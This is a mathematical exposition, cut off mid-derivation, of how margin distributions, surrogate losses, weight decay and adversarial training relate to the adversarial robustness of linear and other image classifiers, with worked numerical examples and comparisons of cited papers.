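# Margin distributions and the adversarial robustness of classifiers

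## Margins, losses and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to a different class, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that changes too slight for a person to see can change the predictions of the best image classifiers.

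A classifier's robustness to adversarial perturbations depends largely on how far inputs lie from its decision boundary, the surface separating the regions of input space that it assigns to different classes. The margin of a labelled input is its distance to this boundary, counted as negative if the input lies on the wrong side. A correctly classified input with a large margin stays correctly classified unless the perturbation is large. Each input in a data set has its own margin, and researchers disagree about which summary of these margins best indicates robustness. Some use the smallest margin and others use the average. Training complicates the choice because a procedure that increases one can decrease the other.

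### Linear classifiers and the smallest perturbation

The simplest case is a binary linear classifier, which has a weight vector w and a scalar bias b and gives each input x the score s(x) = w·x + b. It assigns x to class +1 if the score is positive and to class −1 if the score is negative. The boundary is the set of points with score zero, which is a hyperplane perpendicular to w (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

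The Euclidean distance from x to this boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *MANO* (2024), a paper on estimating a model's accuracy without labels, gives a short proof. The point x + tw lies on the line through x perpendicular to the boundary, and its score is s(x) + t‖w‖². This score is zero when t = −s(x)/‖w‖², so the distance from x to the boundary is |t|·‖w‖ = |s(x)|/‖w‖.

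No shorter step reaches the boundary. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖·‖δ‖. To cancel the score, |w·δ| must be at least |s(x)|, so ‖δ‖ must be at least |s(x)|/‖w‖. The shortest step ends on the boundary itself, where the two classes tie, and any further movement in the same direction carries the input across. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, therefore prefer to use the mirror image of x on the far side of the boundary. This point is twice as far from x as the boundary is, and its score is that of x with the opposite sign, so the classifier assigns the wrong class with the same confidence as it assigned the right one.

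Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten but doesn't move the boundary, so every point's distance to the boundary stays the same. The score s(x) and the signed distance d(x) are related by s(x) = ‖w‖·d(x).

The equality between distance and smallest perturbation does not depend on linearity. Wu and Yu prove it for any classifier and any norm (a norm is a way of measuring the size of a vector) in their Proposition 1. Let F be the region of inputs that share the predicted class of x. A perturbation changes the answer exactly when it moves x out of F, so the smallest one is as long as the distance from x to the complement of F. Since x lies inside F, that is the distance to F's boundary. (The proposition as printed gives the distance to F itself, which would be zero; the proof uses the complement.)

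Pixels have a fixed range of brightness, so the nearest boundary point may not be a valid image. The smallest valid perturbation is then larger than the formula for linear classifiers gives. For deep neural networks, Wu and Yu note that computing the exact distance is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The logit margin, which is the gap between a network's score for the correct class and its highest other score, is easy to compute but is not a distance. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods for robustness, distinguishes the two.

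### Perturbations in other norms

An attacker who may change every pixel by a small amount faces a different limit from one who must keep the total Euclidean length small. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, describes the first case: it is the largest change in any single coordinate. Both belong to the family of p-norms, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 2 for the Euclidean norm and p → ∞ for the maximum norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the distance for all of them:

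|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator is the dual norm, the largest value of w·δ when ‖δ‖_p is at most 1. The argument is the same as before, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the point x = (2, 1) a score of 10. The Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is (−1.2, −1.6), in the direction of −w. In the maximum norm the distance is 10/7, about 1.43, and the perturbation that achieves it changes both coordinates by about −1.43. A second classifier with w = (5, 0) also gives x a score of 10 and a Euclidean distance of 2, but its maximum-norm distance is 10/5 = 2. The second classifier is therefore more robust at x in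 the maximum norm but not in the Euclidean norm, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the norm.

The gap between the norms widens with the number of coordinates. If all d weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖, so for an image of 784 pixels the maximum-norm distance to the boundary is 1/28 of the Euclidean one. Zhao thinks the way these many small changes add up is the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not a numerical accident. Tanay and Griffin disagree, arguing that adversarial examples exist where the boundary passes close to the data, whatever the dimension. The formula is compatible with their objection, because more pixels can raise the score in the numerator as well as the norm in the denominator, in which case dimension alone does not determine how close the boundary is.

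### The margins of a data set

Each point xᵢ has a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. Its margin under a linear classifier is yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖, which is positive if the classifier labels the point correctly and negative if not. The margins of all the points in a data set form its margin distribution. The smallest is the minimum margin, and the mean is the average margin. If a hyperplane can separate the data without error, the max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the largest minimum margin.

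Robust accuracy is the share of points that the classifier classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size in a stated norm. For a linear classifier, a point counts towards this share if its margin in that norm exceeds that size.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "robustness margin" for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get any point in the data set wrong. This equals the minimum margin if the classifier gets every point right. If it gets any point wrong, the robustness margin is zero, because that point needs no perturbation, while the minimum margin is negative.

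Three papers central to the subject use "average margin", or a related term, for three different quantities. Tanay and Griffin average the signed distances and call this the adversarial distance. Wu and Yu define the margin of a single point with a sign, but their formula for the average takes absolute values, so a misclassified point far from the boundary raises it. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, average the signed scores yᵢ·s(xᵢ) without dividing by ‖w‖, so scaling up the weights can raise a positive average without moving the boundary.

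Three points are enough to compare these numbers. Let (1, 4) and (2, 3) have label +1 and (−3, 4) have label −1. Classifier A has weights (1, 0), classifier B has weights (0, 10), and neither has a bias. The margins are 1, 2 and 3 under A, and 4, 3 and −4 under B. The last is negative because B misclassifies the third point.

| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | 1 | −4 |
| Average signed distance (Tanay and Griffin) | 2 | 1 |
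| Average absolute distance (Wu and Yu) | 2 | 3.67 |
| Average unnormalised score (Olfat and Aswani) | 2 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy, perturbations up to 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robust accuracy, perturbations up to 2.5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A leads on the signed average, and B leads on the other two. B leads on average absolute distance because that measure counts the distance of its misclassified point as positive. It leads on average score because its weight vector is long. With weights (0, 1), its boundary would be the same and its average score would be 1. The last two rows show that the classifier that is more robust at 0.5 is less robust at 2.5, so none of the averages should be trusted too far.

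The signed and absolute averages are equal when the classifier makes no errors on the data, but they can differ widely for one of Wu and Yu's networks, which classifies only 54% of a set of small photographs correctly under standard training. Using unnormalised scores matters less when something else limits the weights, and Olfat and Aswani assume a bound on the scores in their theorem and penalise ‖w‖² in their linear classifier. Still, only the signed average of distances is the mean of the margins as defined above.

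### Losses, training and attacks

Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly. It moves the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers a loss fastest, and almost every small change in the weights leaves the number of errors unchanged. Practitioners instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother penalty on z = y·s(x). The hinge loss is max(1 − z, 0), and the logistic loss, which Tanay and Griffin call softplus, is ln(1 + e^(−z)). For a point on the boundary (z = 0), the hinge loss is 1 and the logistic loss is 0.69. For a point with z = 2, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is 0.13. Both losses therefore penalise some points that the classifier already gets right. How far from the boundary the penalty extends depends on ‖w‖, because z is a score and not a distance.

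Logistic regression is a linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss. A support vector machine, or SVM, minimises the average hinge loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours a large margin. If every training point must satisfy y·s(x) ≥ 1, then every point lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the shortest weight vector that meets the condition gives the largest minimum margin. The hinge loss relaxes the condition by allowing violations, with a loss of 1 − y·s(x) for each point that violates it.

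Weight decay shrinks the weights w at each training step by subtracting ηλw, where η is the step size. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, since the gradient of that penalty is λw.

Adversarial training trains for robustness directly. For each training point, it searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed point. A linear classifier doesn't need this search. The worst perturbation lowers y·s(x) by exactly ε‖w‖_q, by the definition of the dual norm, so training minimises the ordinary loss at y·s(x) − ε‖w‖_q. The objective therefore includes the length of the weights without a separate penalty. Olfat and Aswani cite several earlier proofs that adversarial training of linear classifiers is a kind of regularisation, the general term for such restraints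 on a model.

Networks offer no such shortcut, so attackers follow gradients. The fast gradient sign method adds ε to each coordinate where the loss's gradient is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. On a linear classifier this is the best possible attack in the maximum norm, and the equal shift of both coordinates in the example above has this form. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. If an attack succeeds, the distance to the boundary is at most the size of the perturbation it found. A failed attack proves nothing, as Zhao stresses, because a better search might have succeeded. Ruling out every perturbation up to some size requires a proof, and that size is called a certified radius.

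Most experiments on these questions use one of two public image sets. MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and lorries, and is much harder to classify.

### From voting methods to adversarial examples

Researchers first studied margins to explain accuracy on new data, without considering attackers. Vapnik worked on maximal-margin classifiers with Boser and Guyon, and then with Cortes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that a classifier cannot separate without errors. Only a few training points, the support vectors, determine the margin of the optimal hyperplane.

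Interest in the whole distribution of margins came from work on boosting. A boosting algorithm such as AdaBoost trains simple classifiers in turn, focuses each new one on the examples that were hardest for the earlier ones, and combines them by a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a data set of letters. The training error reached zero after five rounds, but the test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.1% after a thousand, even though the combined classifier was growing more complex. They argued that this happened because the margins were still growing. They defined an example's margin as the weight of the votes for the correct class minus the largest weight for any wrong class, a number between −1 and 1. About 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did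 after a hundred.

Schapire and colleagues reasoned that a large vote margin protects the answer against small changes to the classifier, specifically to the weights of the vote. An adversary changes the input instead, and the vote margin is not a distance in input space.

Breiman challenged the margin theory of boosting in 1999 with arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that reached larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but typically did worse on test data. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) recounts that Reyzin and Schapire found in 2006 that the comparison was unfair, because arc-gv had been building much deeper trees. When they repeated it with single-split trees, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but the rest of its margin distribution was poor. Interest then moved away from the minimum margin. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory* (2019) describes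 MD-Boost, a 2010 algorithm by Shen and Li that raises the average margin and reduces the variance.

Szegedy and colleagues defined robustness as the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction, which made distance in input space the quantity of interest. Tanay and Griffin came to this distance through support vector machines, and trace their idea to work by Marron and colleagues on data piling. Data piling occurs in SVMs with many dimensions and few examples, when many training points end up at the same distance from the boundary. In the same year, Olfat and Aswani proposed adding the average score to the training objective to improve both accuracy and robustness. Wu and Yu, who cite Breiman and Schapire for the notion of a margin distribution, argued that the average margin indicates robustness better than the minimum does.

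The same geometry can also be used to detect attacks. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) starts from the known guarantee that if the gap in scores at x is q(x), and this gap changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, then no perturbation shorter than q(x)/L changes the answer. For a binary linear classifier with gap |s(x)|, L is ‖w‖ and the guarantee is the distance formula. The paper treats an unusually small gap as a sign that someone may have tampered with the input, because an attacker limited to small perturbations can push an input only a little way past the boundary.

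## What a loss rewards when the weights are small and when they are large

Tanay and Griffin used one substitution to show that the effect of lowering a linear classifier's average training loss depends on the length of its weight vector. When the weights are small, a lower loss means a larger average margin. When they are large, it means that misclassified points are closer to the boundary.

### The weight norm as a scale

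A loss f gives point i the penalty f(yᵢ·s(xᵢ)). A score is ‖w‖ times a signed distance, so yᵢ·s(xᵢ) equals ‖w‖mᵢ, where mᵢ is the point's margin. The average loss over n points, known as the empirical risk, is therefore

R = (1/n) Σ f(‖w‖mᵢ).

The margins depend only on where the boundary lies, and the loss is computed from the margins multiplied by ‖w‖. This scaling does not change the number of errors, but it does affect the hinge and logistic losses.

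For example, suppose the training points (−0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.3) have label +1, and (−3, −0.4) has label −1. Classifiers P and Q have no bias. P's weight vector lies along the first axis, which gives margins of −0.5, 1 and 3. Q's lies along the second axis, which gives margins of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. P has a larger average margin than Q (1.17 versus 0.3), but it misclassifies the first point, while Q classifies all three correctly.

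### Small weights and the average margin

The hinge loss max(1 − z, 0) equals 1 − z when z is at most 1. If no scaled margin ‖w‖mᵢ exceeds 1, the hinge risk is therefore 1 − ‖w‖m̄, where m̄ is the average margin. If some scaled margins exceed 1, this formula gives too low a value because it assigns those points a negative loss when their true loss is zero.

The logistic loss is curved everywhere, so a straight line only approximates it. Its Taylor series around zero is ln(1 + e^(−z)) = ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8 − …, which gives

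R ≈ ln 2 − ½‖w‖m̄ + ⅛‖w‖²·(mean of mᵢ²).

Tanay and Griffin keep only the terms up to first order and write both losses as R ≈ α − β‖w‖m̄, where m̄ is the average margin, with α = β = 1 for the hinge loss and α = ln 2, β = ½ for the logistic loss. At a fixed small norm, minimising either risk maximises the average margin. Every point counts equally, so moving one from a margin of 3 to 4 lowers the risk as much as moving another from −0.5 to 0.5, although only the second move corrects an error.

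The next term in the expansion of the logistic loss penalises the mean squared margin, which is m̄² plus the variance of the margins. If two boundaries have the same average margin, the one whose margins vary less therefore has the lower logistic risk. As the weights shrink, this effect falls in proportion to ‖w‖², faster than the effect of the average margin.

Whether the weights are small depends on the scale of the data. A weight norm of 0.1 is small if the margins are around 1 and large if they are around 1,000, so changing the units of the pixels can change whether the same norm counts as small or large.

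Whenever the average margin is positive, the risk falls as ‖w‖ grows, so training also needs a term that keeps the norm small. Tanay and Griffin add the usual penalty λ‖w‖². For a given boundary direction, the penalized risk α − β‖w‖m̄ + λ‖w‖² is smallest at ‖w‖ = βm̄/(2λ), where it equals α − β²m̄²/(4λ). The direction with the largest average margin gives the lowest value, so the penalty doesn't change which direction is best. Doubling λ halves ‖w‖, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

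### Large weights and the error distance

With ‖w‖ factored out, the hinge loss is ‖w‖·max(1/‖w‖ − mᵢ, 0), which penalises every point whose margin is below 1/‖w‖. This threshold goes to zero as the weights grow, so the loss approaches ‖w‖·max(−mᵢ, 0). The logistic loss has the same limit, since ln(1 + e^(−z)) is close to −z when z is very negative and close to zero when z is large. Both risks therefore approach ‖w‖ times the error distance, which is the total distance by which misclassified points lie on the wrong side of the boundary, divided by the number of all points.

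| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 1.167 | 0.300 |
| Error distance | 0.167 | 0 |
| Hinge risk at ‖w‖ = 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.970 |
| Logistic risk at ‖w‖ = 0.1 | 0.639 | 0.678 |
| Hinge risk at ‖w‖ = 10 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Logistic risk at ‖w‖ = 10 | 1.669 | 0.065 |

P has the lower risk when the weights have a norm of 0.1, but Q does when the norm is 10. Changing the norm leaves the boundaries and margins the same.

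The approximations are good, but some are closer than others. For P at a norm of 0.1, the linear formula gives the hinge risk exactly and puts the logistic risk at 0.635. Adding the squared-margin term, 0.004, gives the true value of 0.639. At a norm of 10, the error distance predicts a risk of 1.667 for P. The logistic risk is almost the same, but the hinge risk exceeds the prediction by 0.333. This difference equals P's error rate, because the hinge loss on a misclassified point is 1 plus ‖w‖ times its distance. At a norm of 100, the hinge risk is 17 and the prediction is 16.67, so the difference matters less as the norm grows.

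A small error distance usually goes with few errors, but it doesn't guarantee them. In Tanay and Griffin's extreme case, all the data lie on the boundary, so the error distance is zero, yet every point counts as an error under their convention. A single mislabelled point far from its class can also contribute more to the error distance than dozens of points that are barely misclassified.

If a hyperplane can separate the classes, every separating boundary has an error distance of zero, so they all tie in the limit. Which boundary has the lowest risk then depends on the small losses that remain on correctly classified points, and the points with the smallest margins contribute most of that loss. For example, at a norm of 10, the point with margin 0.2 contributes about two-thirds of Q's logistic risk. As ‖w‖ grows, the boundary with the lowest logistic risk therefore approaches the max-margin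 boundary.

Tanay and Griffin use the two limits to explain why some linear classifiers are easy to attack. Suppose one noisy point lies among the points of the other class. With large weights, this point may be the only one with a substantial loss, so the boundary turns to put it on the correct side, even if that brings the boundary close to the other points. With small weights, the noisy point is only one of n points that affect the boundary, and the others together have more influence.

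### The average margin and the class means

For two classes of equal size, the average margin has a simple geometric form. Let i be the mean of the points with label −1, j the mean of those with label +1, and ŵ = w/‖w‖. The average margin in the positive class is ŵ·j + b/‖w‖, and in the negative class it is −ŵ·i − b/‖w‖. Each class makes up half the data, so the bias cancels and

m̄ = ½ŵ·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖cos θ.

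The tilting angle θ is the angle between w and the line from one class mean to the other. The centroid classifier, whose weight vector points along that line, has θ = 0 and the largest average margin of any linear classifier. If the class means are 4 apart, this maximum is 2. A classifier tilted by 60° has an average margin of 1, and the average goes to zero as the angle approaches 90°. Tanay and Griffin point out that a strongly tilted boundary can still separate the classes without error when the data vary little in the direction of the tilt.

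The formula depends on the data only through the two means. Two tight clusters and two broad, overlapping clouds with the same means have the same ceiling of ½‖j − i‖, although a boundary between the clouds must misclassify many points. Tanay and Griffin treat a high average margin as a sign of robustness, partly on the grounds that it limits the number of misclassified images. This is only loosely true, since P has almost four times Q's average margin but one more error.

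In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) arrived at the same upper bound from a different definition of robustness. They measure it by the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the answer was right. For a linear classifier, this is the average unsigned distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues note in the 2017 journal version that including wrong answers makes their measure larger than one that counts only the perturbations needed to cause an error.

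Their bound for balanced classes and a boundary through the origin is

average distance ≤ ½‖j − i‖ + 2M·(error rate),

where M is the length of the longest input. They derive it from a lemma that covers other kinds of classifier too, but the linear case follows directly from the two quantities above. A misclassified point has a negative margin, and making it positive adds twice its distance. The average distance therefore equals the average margin plus twice the error distance. The average margin is at most ½‖j − i‖. No point is more than M from a boundary through the origin, so the error distance is at most M times the error rate.

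The bound holds for every linear classifier, however anyone trained it. If the class means are close together, an accurate linear classifier cannot have a large average distance. The bound says less about inaccurate ones: with M = 10, an error rate of 5% already adds 1 to the right-hand side. For classes of unequal size, or a boundary that misses the origin, Fawzi and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes:

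average distance ≤ ‖p₊j − p₋i‖ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4·(error rate)).

They illustrate the ceiling with square images of d pixels. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small constant a in the first class and darker by a in the second. Averaged over all positions, the lines contribute equally to both class means, so the means differ only in brightness and lie 2a√d apart. A linear classifier that sums the pixels classifies every image correctly, and every image lies a√d from its boundary, which equals the ceiling. If a is 0.1/√d, that distance is 0.1, and a barely visible change in brightness reverses the classification.

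The ceiling applies only to linear classifiers. For images of four pixels, Fawzi and colleagues construct a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of the line. It also makes no errors, and its average distance is 1/√2, about 0.71, for any value of a. A low ceiling does not make a linear classifier sensitive to random noise. For the pixel-summing classifier with 2,500 pixels, a random perturbation must be at least 15 times as long as an adversarial one to change the answer 1% of the time.

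### The unhinged loss

In the small-norm limit, a loss behaves like its tangent line at zero. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) studied this line as a loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. Their unhinged loss is 1 − z, the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. For linear classifiers, it has no minimum unless the weights are constrained or regularized, because larger scores on correctly classified points can lower it without limit.

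With the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² and no bias, setting the gradient to zero gives the optimal weights directly:

w = (1/λ)·(mean of yᵢxᵢ) = (1/λ)(p₊j − p₋i).

When the classes are balanced, this is the centroid classifier's direction. The penalty strength λ changes only the length of w, so it doesn't affect predictions.

The same holds with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their feature vectors, which lets a linear method produce curved boundaries in input space. The optimal score of a new input is its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones, with each average weighted by its class's share of the examples and the difference divided by λ. This classifier compares class centroids in feature space. The average margin it maximises there need not correspond to average distance in input space, where an attacker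 changes the input.

van Rooyen and colleagues prove two results about strong regularisation of other losses. The one for support vector machines is exact: if no feature vector is longer than M and λ is at least M², the SVM and the unhinged loss have the same optimal weights. Their proof uses a known bound on the length of the SVM's weight vector, 1/√λ. All scores are then at most M/√λ, which is at most 1, so no training point reaches the flat part of the hinge loss. For images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, M is at most 28, and λ = 784 is enough. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the same guarantee needs a λ of about 51 million.

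The other result covers any twice-differentiable convex potential, a class that includes the logistic loss. Such a loss is convex, nonnegative and nonincreasing in z, has a negative slope at z = 0, and tends to zero as z grows. As λ grows, the direction of its optimal weights approaches that of the unhinged solution. The directions match only in the limit, because the loss keeps some curvature at any finite λ.

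The proof also bounds how quickly the directions converge as the weights shrink. For the logistic loss with ‖w‖ at most 1/M, the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 − M²‖w‖/(4‖μ‖), where μ is the mean of yᵢxᵢ. If M = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 0.004 is guaranteed to lie within about 8° of the unhinged direction. The closer μ is to zero, the smaller the weights have to be for the same guarantee, and if μ is zero the unhinged direction is undefined.

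Bedo, Sanderson and Kowalczyk, in *An efficient alternative to SVM based recursive feature elimination*, had earlier proved that most forms of SVM, suitably rescaled, converge to a centroid classifier as regularisation grows ever stronger. They proved the same for ridge regression, which uses a squared loss. They wanted to choose informative features. On two tasks of identifying a text's author and three genomic tasks, they found that the centroid classifier performed about as well as the SVM method it replaced, sometimes better, and ran about ten times faster.

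van Rooyen and colleagues were interested in wrong labels. If each label flips independently with probability ρ below one half, the expected value of yx shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ but keeps its direction, so the noise doesn't turn the ideal unhinged classifier. A loss that concentrates on misclassified points has no such protection. On a small artificial problem with 800 training examples, 40% of them mislabelled, and almost no regularisation, the hinge loss produced an average test error of 42% and the unhinged loss produced none.

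Ignoring which points are hard to classify can also increase error. On one of the public data sets that van Rooyen and colleagues tabulate, with no label noise, the unhinged classifier had an error of 19% and the hinge classifier 5%. They had chosen each classifier's threshold separately to suit the training data, so the unhinged classifier probably did worse because the class means gave it the wrong direction, not because its threshold was badly placed.

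### The bias

Because b cancels in the average margin, the average does not determine the boundary's position. When the classes are balanced, shifting the boundary parallel to itself adds as much to the margins of one class as it takes from the other, so the average stays the same. Tanay and Griffin use this to explain why heavily regularised SVMs in their digit experiments had very high training and test errors. The SVMs' weight vectors pointed in the same direction as the centroid classifier's, but their boundaries were in the wrong place.

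With the hinge loss, the risk is exactly the same for every bias that keeps all scaled margins at or below 1. When ‖w‖ is small, these biases allow a wide range of boundary positions. If ‖w‖ is 0.01, changing b by 1 moves the boundary by 100 units.

The logistic loss behaves better because of its squared term. For balanced classes, b enters the approximation only through the mean of the squared scores, (w·xᵢ + b)². This mean is smallest when the average score is zero, so the best boundary passes through the mean of all the training points, midway between i and j. The problem therefore requires both small weights and a loss that is exactly linear near zero.

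Unequal classes are harder to deal with, whichever loss is used. The average margin becomes

m̄ = ŵ·(p₊j − p₋i) + (p₊ − p₋)b/‖w‖.

If two-thirds of the points are positive, moving the boundary one unit away from the positive class raises the average margin by a third of a unit. The boundary can move any distance, so the average margin has no maximum. When the boundary is far enough away, the classifier assigns every input to the positive class and has a very large average margin.

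The actual losses are not linear, so they eventually stop the decision boundary from retreating, but only after it has passed every training point. As ‖w‖ goes to zero with an unpenalised bias, all scores approach b. When two-thirds of the points are positive, the best b is ln(p₊/p₋) ≈ 0.69 for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss. Both values are positive, so once ‖w‖ is small enough, every training point receives a positive score, including those in the negative class.

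The direction of the weights can also change. For the logistic loss, the bias makes the slope of the loss steeper for each point in the smaller class, just enough to offset the difference in class sizes, and w still points along j − i. For the hinge loss, the points of the larger class have scores near 1, where the slope jumps from −1 to 0. Only some of these points influence w, so its direction depends on the shape of the class as well as its mean. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit Bedo and colleagues with showing that the limit of an SVM with an unpenalised bias depends on the distribution of the data.

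Leaving out the bias avoids the retreat but makes the result depend on the choice of origin. For the three points in the example above, p₊j − p₋i is (1.17, 0.3), about 14° from the first axis. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of every point leaves j − i unchanged but rotates p₊j − p₋i to about 72° from that axis. Giving each class half of the total weight in the loss removes this dependence and restores the formula for balanced classes. The threshold still has to be set, and van Rooyen and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data.

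### Adversarial training as a shift of the margins

Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small and so changes the scale of the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, used the same notation to describe what adversarial training does. The worst Euclidean perturbation of size ε reduces a point's margin from m to m − ε. Since this holds for every point, adversarial training shifts the whole margin distribution by −ε, and the risk becomes

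R = (1/n) Σ f(‖w‖(mᵢ − ε)).

In the small-norm limit, the adversarial loss is α − β‖w‖m̄ + βε‖w‖. At a fixed norm, the last term is the same for every direction, so adversarial and ordinary training both lead to the direction with the largest average margin, which for balanced classes is the centroid classifier's direction. The adversary only adds a penalty on the norm of the weights, proportional to ‖w‖ rather than to ‖w‖² as in weight decay.

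Even when the weights are large, adversarial training penalises correctly classified points that an attacker could push across the boundary, which weight decay cannot do. The hinge loss penalises every point with a margin below ε + 1/‖w‖, and increasing ‖w‖ lowers this threshold towards ε but never below it. At a norm of 10, the hinge risks of P and Q are as follows.

| Size of the perturbation, ε | P | Q |
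|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 5.67 | 8.00 |

Q classifies every unperturbed point correctly, so it has the lower risk until the perturbations are large enough to outweigh that advantage. At a norm of 0.1, P has the lower risk for all three values of ε, by 0.087 each time.

A large enough ε stops training from learning anything. For a convex loss, the average loss is never less than the loss at the average, so if the average of mᵢ − ε is zero or negative for every boundary, no classifier can achieve a lower risk than f(0), the risk with zero weights and no bias. For balanced classes this happens once ε reaches ½‖j − i‖, the upper bound on the average margin. Weight decay has no such threshold, since the optimal weight length βm̄/(2λ) is small but positive for any λ.

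Galloway and colleagues consider weight decay the sounder method because it remains stable at every strength, whereas adversarial training is limited to small perturbations. They report that logistic regression on two digits failed to train when they raised ε to 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The calculation supports their claim about stability, but it is less clear that stability makes weight decay the better method. An ε above the ceiling requires a larger average margin than any linear classifier can achieve, including one trained with weight decay.

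### Why the maximum norm is different

An adversary who may change every coordinate by up to ε lowers each y·s(x) by ε‖w‖₁. In the small-norm limit, with balanced classes, the risk is

α − β(½w·(j − i) − ε‖w‖₁).

When the Euclidean norm of w is fixed, ‖w‖₁ can still be anywhere from ‖w‖ to √d·‖w‖ in d dimensions. The adversary's term therefore depends on the direction of the weights, and adversarial training no longer yields the same direction as ordinary training.

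Let gₖ be half the difference between the class means in coordinate k. A weight wₖ with the same sign as gₖ contributes |wₖ|(|gₖ| − ε) to the expression in brackets. If |gₖ| exceeds ε in at least one coordinate, the best weights at a fixed Euclidean norm have magnitudes proportional to |gₖ| − ε where this is positive and are zero elsewhere. Adversarial training therefore gives zero weight to every coordinate in which the class means differ by less than 2ε.

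Suppose the means differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, so g = (2, 0.5). Ordinary training with small weights gives the direction (2, 0.5). Against perturbations of up to 0.5 per coordinate, the best direction is (1.5, 0), which gives the second coordinate zero weight.

The shift becomes uniform again if ‖w‖₁ is held fixed and margins are measured in the maximum norm. Galloway and colleagues therefore add a penalty on ‖w‖₁ when they train against the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced that attack, suggested that the adversary's penalty disappears once a model's predictions are confident enough. Galloway and colleagues reply that this happens only if the confident predictions are also correct, which requires a small ε. With small weights the penalty cannot disappear, because every point is still on the sloping part of the loss.

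## From the margin distribution to robust accuracy

When a linear classifier's weights are small, training increases its average margin. But the damage an attacker can do with perturbations up to a given size depends on how many points have margins below that size, and the average margin only loosely constrains this number.

### The robust-accuracy curve and its area

Robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is the share of the n points whose margins exceed ε. Plotted against ε, it starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, drops by 1/n at each positive margin, and reaches zero at the largest margin. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed judging classifiers by the whole curve instead of by its value at one chosen ε. They plot the share of errors, which is one minus robust accuracy.

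The area under the curve is easy to calculate. A point with a positive margin m adds 1/n to the height of the curve for every ε from 0 to m, so it adds m/n to the area. A misclassified point adds nothing. The area is therefore the mean of the positive margins, with every other margin counted as zero. The average margin also includes the negative margins, whose sum divided by n is minus the error distance, so

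average margin = area − error distance.

Wu and Yu use the average of absolute distances, which is the area plus the error distance. In the earlier comparison, classifier A has margins of 1, 2 and 3 and an area of 2, while classifier B has margins of 4, 3 and −4 and an area of 2.33. B has the larger area, but its error distance of 1.33 makes its average margin smaller than A's.

The area under the robust accuracy curve weights every perturbation size equally. Suppose instead that the size of an attack is random, and G(t) is the probability that it is less than t. A correctly classified point with margin m stays correctly classified with probability G(m), so the expected accuracy is the mean of G(mᵢ), with misclassified points counted as zero. If the size is uniformly distributed between 0 and τ, this mean is the area under the curve up to τ, divided by τ. The term that Wu and Yu add to their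 training objective is that area. They count only correctly classified points and, unlike the average margin, cap each distance at τ to keep outliers from dominating.

The average still puts some limits on the curve. Let M be the largest margin and p the robust accuracy at ε. The points above ε have margins of at most M and the others have margins of at most ε, so the average margin m̄ is at most pM + (1 − p)ε. Solving for p gives

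robust accuracy at ε ≥ (m̄ − ε)/(M − ε),

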